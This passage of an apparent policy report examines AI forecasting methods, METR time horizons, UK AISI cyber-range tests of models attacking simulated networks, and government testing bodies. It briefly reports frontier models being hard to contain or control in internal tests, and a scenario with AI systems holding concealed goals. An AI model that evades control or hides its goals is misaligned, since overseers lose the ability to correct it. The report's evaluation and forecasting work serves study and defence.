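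Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They overestimated green technology, so they did not simply expect little to change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The institute notes that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules. Still, a ministry can draw a trend line for almost nothing, and it should ask any panel it pays for why the panel's forecast differs from the line. It also cannot rely on the most accurate forecasters for a view of the year 2100, because short-run accuracy had no significant correlation with views on long-term risk.

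The institute has run a standing panel since June 2025. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's best-known result comes from a survey in April and May 2026, which the institute published that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Under the survey's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

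Those dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it existed, and, if so, a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2039. The overall chance is therefore roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, and it reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians from separate questions. For a government, the 20 per cent chance by 2039 may matter more than the headline date of 2050, because many preparations are worth making at those odds.

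### Task time horizons

Most trend models extend a measure from METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists on self-contained tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the agent's speed, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a human two hours.

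If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where a larger *k* makes success fall off faster as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), reports a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Those figures make *k* about 0.8 and give GPT-5 a 26 per cent chance on a task that takes a person eight hours. An agency that needed success 99 times in 100 would have to keep to tasks that take a person about half a minute, if the curve holds that far out. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

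METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period but 130.8 days since 2023. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, and there are 511 days from its release to the end of 2026. At the slower rate, that allows 2.6 doublings and the horizon would reach 14 hours. At the faster rate, it allows 3.9 doublings and the horizon would reach 34 hours. By the end of 2028, the first year of the next EU budget, the two rates would give about 180 hours and 1,650 hours, or a month of full-time work against most of a year. Both projections use the same dataset and differ only in how far back the forecaster starts the trend.

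Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, made this kind of calculation in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she forecast 24 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In February, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. By March, her guess had risen to over 100 hours, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her January forecast was probably too low, but that will be hard to confirm, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks described on its page.

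*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the faster doubling rate seen since 2023, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by only about five months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through that easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the faster doubling.

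A bigger difficulty is that METR's original tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most office work has neither. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The newest models' evaluation designs reached "borderline above the bar", though, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

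*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's published figures for AI performance on their own staff's work. The extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success for September 2026. By Naam's ratios, the companies' figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because no model can reach 80 per cent at any length if more than a fifth of the jobs staff hand over are impossible as stated. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large for officials to treat METR's horizon as the length of job an agent could take over in a ministry.

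### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It also maintains a model that forecasts when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. The model originally used time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

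In the simplest version of the model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His starting figure was a compromise between an experiment by METR, which found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated 4. METR thought its own result was too low. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. Anyone can redo this calculation with other inputs, which isn't possible with most executives' forecasts.

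The group revises its forecasts often and gives reasons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new data, but he had also lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon needed for the milestone from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The November revision was larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than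 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

The group was right to change its mind and to publish the miss, but officials should be slow to accept its new forecast in full. This independent forecast now depends heavily on Anthropic's private records, which METR could not publish in full. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. The model also gave the actual result a probability of under 4 per cent, which is a reason to trust it less, whether its dates then move earlier or later. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although the post that announced them argued for a pause.

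### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, which is a reason to expect that their forecasts for 2025 were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario. The table combines some of these results with others from the Forecasting Research Institute.

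| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025, Epoch AI | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| The same test, mid-2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Security contests (Cybench), end of 2025, Epoch AI | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025, Epoch AI | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
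| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025, Epoch AI | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too slow |
| Experts' forecast of the longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too slow |
| Experts' forecast of carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024, Forecasting Research Institute | 0.60m tonnes | 0.01m tonnes | Too fast |

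The 421 respondents forecast most of the benchmarks closely but were less accurate on effects outside the laboratory. They also gave a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for model autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent each time, although this is again a very small sample.

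Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead takes 16 months. The scenario was too fast, but officials who planned for it in April 2025 would have been closer to what happened than those who planned for little change.

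The panel's time-horizon forecasts look too cautious by comparison. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that some model would manage eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings beyond that, and at METR's two doubling rates a model would reach it between November 2026 and February 2027. Most panellists answered before METR's result appeared, but anyone who still expects 2030 would need to explain why the trend should slow sharply.

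### GPT-5 and the supposed wall

Negele and colleagues point out that GPT-5 scored in line with earlier trends on several widely used tests, although many commentators found it underwhelming and some declared that AI progress was stalling. They also cite research suggesting that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that many smaller releases in between had hidden it.

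METR's figures also show that GPT-5 was close to trend. OpenAI's o3, released 113 days before GPT-5, had a horizon of 92 minutes. If horizons double every 210 days, GPT-5 should have reached about 134 minutes, and it reached 137. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reacted more usefully than the commentators. He had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by then, and he accepted that they had not. But he also noted that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically, so progress had been somewhat faster than usual.

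A single release can count against a specific forecast. One commenter under tdo's post took GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against a curve in *AI 2027* that reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter was right, and *AI 2027* later acknowledged that the curve had been drawn wrongly. The same commenter thought GPT-5 would be the biggest release of the year, but in November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50 per cent horizon of about five hours was more than double GPT-5's.

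Releases that beat the trend can mislead in the same way. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon at the faster doubling rate gives about 6 hours for February 2026. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that, but its margin of error included 6 hours, so the result did not show that the trend had accelerated. A ministry that reviewed its forecast on fixed dates, using all the models released since the last review, would not have overreacted to either result.

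### Respondents, funders, wording and shared errors

The choice of respondents affects distant forecasts more than near ones. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on their 2025 forecasts as people who expected them later. An organiser can still shift a survey's AGI date by recruiting from a different newsletter. Superforecasters are also a selected group. Most earned the title in geopolitical tournaments, where it often helps to assume that little will change, and that habit may have made them less accurate on the Olympiad question.

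Much of the money for this work comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which regards advanced AI as a possible catastrophe and has funded AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI. Its funding has not secured the answers it might like, since the 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave only a 1 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. A funder has more influence over which questions people ask. A ministry will find far fewer forecasts of when AI could process benefit claims than forecasts about superintelligence.

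Poor wording can make even a good panel's forecasts misleading. The 1 per cent forecast comes true if the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, so it partly predicts what Bostrom will say. On the standing panel, one question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and the forum post *A major flaw* objected that respondents could not choose "none". Another critic pointed out that the question asked what share of panellists would eventually pick each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. A panellist who was certain that progress would fall halfway between two scenarios might answer 50 per cent for each, and a reader would think she was undecided. The institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after the criticism.

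Shared errors are harder to fix, because forecasters read the same charts and one another's posts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows three forecasters connected with *AI 2027* moving their dates later during 2025, and two of them moving theirs earlier again in 2026. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, all using inputs he had guessed himself, gave nearly the same date for Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have chosen those inputs to fit what they already believed.

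## Government testing bodies and their access to unreleased models

A government can measure what AI models can do through its own testing body, rather than depend on developers' records or the published charts that every forecaster reads. The best known testing body is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. The United States has a small testing centre in its Commerce Department, and the European Commission has an AI Office. In 2026 AISI published several results on whether AI can break into company networks, and models improved faster than its staff had expected.

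### How a test becomes evidence

To test an unreleased model, officials need an agreement with the developer about which version they get, for how long and with which protections. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reported that the UK institute tested a pre-release version of that OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November, about a week before its launch. Four days is a short time for such testing, since the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours to get through the institute's hardest test. If the testers had stopped every GPT-6 Astra run after a day, at least half of its successes would have looked like failures.

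The institute's simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions of these exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack chains dozens of steps together, so the institute built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through alone. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

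The testers then have to get the model to do its best, which researchers call elicitation. They choose the instructions and tools and set a limit in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. In a chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the older GPT-4o levels off early while the newest models climb steeply past one million tokens. A limit high enough for GPT-4o would therefore hide much of what the newer models can do. The institute also switched off the safeguards that make OpenAI's public models refuse to help with hacking, to measure the models' ability rather than the quality of the filters.

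### From April to December 2026

In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement than the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, because no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Chance alone would put one of two equally good models three completions ahead of the other more than one time in ten.

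Both of those networks were weakly defended, and the institute had deliberately left a route through The Last Ones. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that this network has no planted route and that its security design was reviewed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its own, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

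When two models both succeed every time, cost and time still show which is better. GPT-6.2 Astra's median success cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took almost three times as long. Forecasters should track cost and time because both can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100 per cent.

Headlines said the model had passed the test in five hours, but that was its fastest run. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months people had needed to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this comparison leaves out how long human attackers would take to pass it.

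The result also has limits that matter for policy. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. No security team was watching for them. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The institute thinks the models can probably do more than it saw. An official can conclude that the models could get through a well-built but unmonitored network from a favourable start, but the institute has not tested whether they could rob a bank without its staff noticing.

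### Forecasting from a measurement

A test result describes what a model could do on the day of the test. Using it to forecast next year's models requires an assumption about progress, and the institute itself underestimated how fast models would improve. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Thesis9 reports that the institute had repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during the year.

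These officials had early access to the models and good reason to take them seriously, yet they still predicted dates that were too late. It is hard to judge how wrong they were, because none of their public statements included a probability. "Not until next year" implies a probability below 50 per cent for 2026, and so a Brier score worse than 0.25, but a forecast of 2 per cent would have been a much bigger mistake than one of 45 per cent.

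The institute now sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. That reasonably describes the past eight months, but it gives a minister no date to plan for. The institute also cannot draw a trend line from its ranges, because it cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Time-horizon extrapolation at least measures every model in the same unit, hours of human work. Range designers also have to forecast capability before they can measure it, because a range that takes five months to build has to challenge the models that will exist when it is finished.

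The institute could improve its forecasts with little extra work by publishing a probability before each new test. It plans a version of Zero Energy with two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. It could state now how likely it thinks a model is to succeed from outside by, say, June 2027, and then use the test result to resolve the forecast.

A measurement can also support a forecast about who will have a capability, which is often what a security ministry needs. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited estimates that Chinese models were three to six months behind the leading American ones. Several of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. If the lag holds for hacking, then between February and May 2027 an open-weight model would match what GPT-6.2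 Astra did in November 2026. That forecast could easily be wrong, because a lag in general ability may not apply to one skill. The institute could check it by running Zero Energy on each new Chinese release.

Negative results need more care than positive ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' security, reports that the model could do serious damage to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In a later test by the institute, the same model broke into Zero Energy on every completed run. Irregular and the institute may have meant different things by "hardened", and the setup error helped the model. Even so, an official who had read Irregular's finding as a limit on the model would have been unprepared for what happened in December.

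A test that finds no dangerous ability in a model is more reassuring the harder the testers tried to find one. Suppose half of all models at some level have a dangerous ability, and a hurried test detects it in only 60 per cent of those. Of 100 models, 50 have the ability, and the test misses it in 20 of them. It correctly finds nothing in the other 50. A model in which the test finds nothing therefore still has a 20 in 70 chance, or 29 per cent, of having the ability. With a thorough test that detects 95 per cent of cases, the chance drops to about 5 per cent.

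Testing bodies can also check what developers say about their own models. Under its safety rules, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets any of several criteria, such as being able to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. In August the company said that it could not rule out this rating for a model it had not yet released. Outsiders had little means of telling whether this was caution or advertising. The institute's December results support the rating. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, some sceptics argued that Mythos's capabilities were overstated, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what a model can do, because it also depends on safeguards, defenders and what criminals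 have tried.

### The British, American and European bodies

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Research body; works with developers by agreement | Voluntary testing; the June 2026 order creates no licensing power | Since August 2026, can demand information and model access |
| Resources | Roughly $80m a year | $10m a year | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit |
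| Publication | Publishes results, costs and limits | Reported halt from June 2026, with at least one exception | Must protect developers' trade secrets |
| Access before release | By agreement; four days of testing for GPT-6.2 Astra | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Doubtful while a model is still in research |

The British institute has the strongest public record of the three but little power to compel anyone. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a developer that disliked its findings could decline to offer its next model. The Zero Energy report does not show how the institute would handle such pressure, because its findings agreed with OpenAI's own rating, and a result that a company wanted to keep quiet would be a better test.

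The EU has the powers that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026). Before then it relied on invitations, such as Anthropic's offer to let the EU's cybersecurity agency use Mythos. The staff numbers in the table come from a parliamentary answer by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The safety unit's forty people, most of whom have a technical background, are a respectable start, but they have to cover every large developer, and a legal right to evaluate models is of limited use without people who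 can build a test like Zero Energy.

The EU's powers may also start too late to cover unreleased models. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption puts developers' internal tests out of the Commission's reach, The Next Web reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026).

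American policy relies on developers' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The three agencies also decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance clearance, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. If companies agree to the full 30 days, the government would have much longer with a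 model than the British institute spent on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The dispute over the American centre

The Commerce Department's centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April the administration removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall took over and left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted him, so the reason for his departure remains unclear.

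In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had usefully exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. In August, Khanna objected that the centre's reports on Chinese models had reportedly stopped covering propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan.

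The halt was only partial. In July the centre and the British institute jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

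In November the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House arrangement was informal. According to the story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

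Both readings are plausible and compatible. A testing body cannot improve decisions if nobody in power listens to it, so the administration's case for moving the officials deserves some weight. The move would worry outsiders much less if the centre were still publishing. Suppose a centre tests ten models and finds three dangerous. If it publishes all seven reassuring reports but only one of the worrying ones, readers see one dangerous model in eight instead of three in ten, even though every published report is accurate. The critics are describing a risk of this kind, not a known case, but it is harder to show that they are wrong while the centre isn't publishing.

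Testing bodies have good reason to keep some of their work secret, because a detailed account of a hacking test could help criminals, or help developers train their models to pass it. But the British institute publishes success rates, costs and limitations, so a testing body can report results without revealing its methods. The Trump administration has been reluctant to explain even its procedures. It refused to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

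### Models that stay inside the company

Giving testing bodies access to models before release works only if companies release those models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

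Because of this gap, public models show forecasters where the technology was some months ago. If a company's best internal model is four months ahead and METR's recent doubling time holds, its time horizon is almost double that of the public one. A longer gap would make progress look slow to outsiders even while it was fast inside the company, which would make the dismissal error more likely. If companies stop releasing their best models, a rule that gives officials 30 days of access before a launch would not give them access to those models.

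The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. These evaluators could follow a model through training and see how staff use it, instead of getting a finished product for a few days. They would then be much better placed to forecast AI capabilities over the next six months.

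The evaluators could also come to see things as the company does. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners in the largest banks, and a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 crisis found that its examiners had been too deferential. Rotating the evaluators between companies would help, as would having colleagues outside the company check their conclusions. The draft bill would put its new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose testing centre has lost two directors this year, so it would not by itself settle the argument about independence. It would also be slow, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which means July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. By comparison, the British institute's best result went from a weakly defended network to Zero Energy in about seven months.

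Evaluators inside a company still depend on what its staff will tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job (Associated Press, "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", October 2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

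The public record does not show who is right. A company has good reasons to control who discusses its unreleased models, and a researcher whose work includes briefing an outside evaluator must be able to answer questions. But the effect on other staff is the same either way. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who is unsure what she may disclose will probably say less to the next evaluator, who may never learn what she left out.

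An access agreement can deal with much of this beforehand by naming the staff whom evaluators may interview without a manager present, listing the information that must stay inside the company, and protecting employees who answer honestly within those limits. It should also require evaluators to report any interview or document the company refused. METR did something similar when it disclosed Anthropic's redactions, so officials knew to trust the published conclusions a little less.

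## Scenarios, probabilities and triggers inside government

Officials have to turn test results, trend lines and company statements into advice a minister can act on, usually in a page or two. Some describe several possible futures and ask how a policy would fare in each. Others estimate the probability of a particular event, or agree in advance which result should change the plan.

### Five British scenarios for 2030

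The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade. The office, which supports the British government's chief scientific adviser, updated a set it had made in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. For that earlier set, its staff picked five factors that were important and highly uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed those that were implausible or contradicted themselves, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

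For the 2026 set, the office kept the method, updated the evidence and separated job losses from adoption. It now scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on six factors: what AI can do, how many companies and countries have the best models, how secure the systems are, how widely people use them, how many workers they displace and how far countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What else happens |
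|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, job losses in a few sectors, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Downloadable models nearly catch up with the best, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Humans stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs, an economic boom |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Widespread job losses, with profits going largely overseas |
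| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems with concealed goals |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios assume the same abilities but lead to very different problems, so a security ministry could not use a capability forecast alone to decide which of them to plan for.

The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can add a policy and ask how it would perform in each future. Suppose a department that handles benefit claims has to choose between hiring caseworkers permanently and hiring them on two-year contracts. The contracts cost £20 million more if AI progress slows, because the department has to recruit again, but save £40 million if progress continues and £60 million if it takes off. The contracts are the better choice as long as the chance of a slowdown is below two-thirds. The department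 still needs a rough probability, but judging whether a slowdown is less than two-thirds likely is much easier than predicting when AGI will arrive.

The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It treats that as outside the scope of its work, and argues that nobody can resolve this kind of uncertainty by collecting data or calculating probabilities. That goes too far, since forecasters have put probabilities on AI milestones and some of them have scored better than others. Readers may also supply their own numbers if the office gives none. Someone who treats the five scenarios as equally likely has given a slowdown 40 per cent and take-off 20 per cent, although no expert estimated either figure. The office could have put probabilities on the three levels of ability, even though it has a reason not to put them on whole scenarios, which is that the real future may mix elements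 of several.

Even in Slow Burn, the lowest scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, so a department that tests its plans against all five scenarios has not tested them against AI stalling at its 2026 level. Slow Burn may also be too low in one respect. Its AI systems still have trouble producing novel insights in 2030, but Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with Alpöge's guidance, five months after the office published the scenarios. Mathematics is only one field, but anyone using Slow Burn as the cautious case should now revise it.

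The office reports that departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely and still ask for them. That is encouraging, though a popular workshop exercise may not have changed any decisions. Other governments use the method too. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop that a think tank and Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, hosted jointly.

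### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

In December 2025 the US Congress used the annual defence act to require the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee to think about advanced AI, with a deadline of 1 April 2026 (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The deputy secretary of defense co-chairs it with the Joint Chiefs' vice chairman. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the department's chief AI officer.

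Congress wants the committee to analyse how AI is forecast to develop over several time horizons, including technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee must also assess what America's adversaries are pursuing, work out how advanced AI would affect commanders, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. It must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

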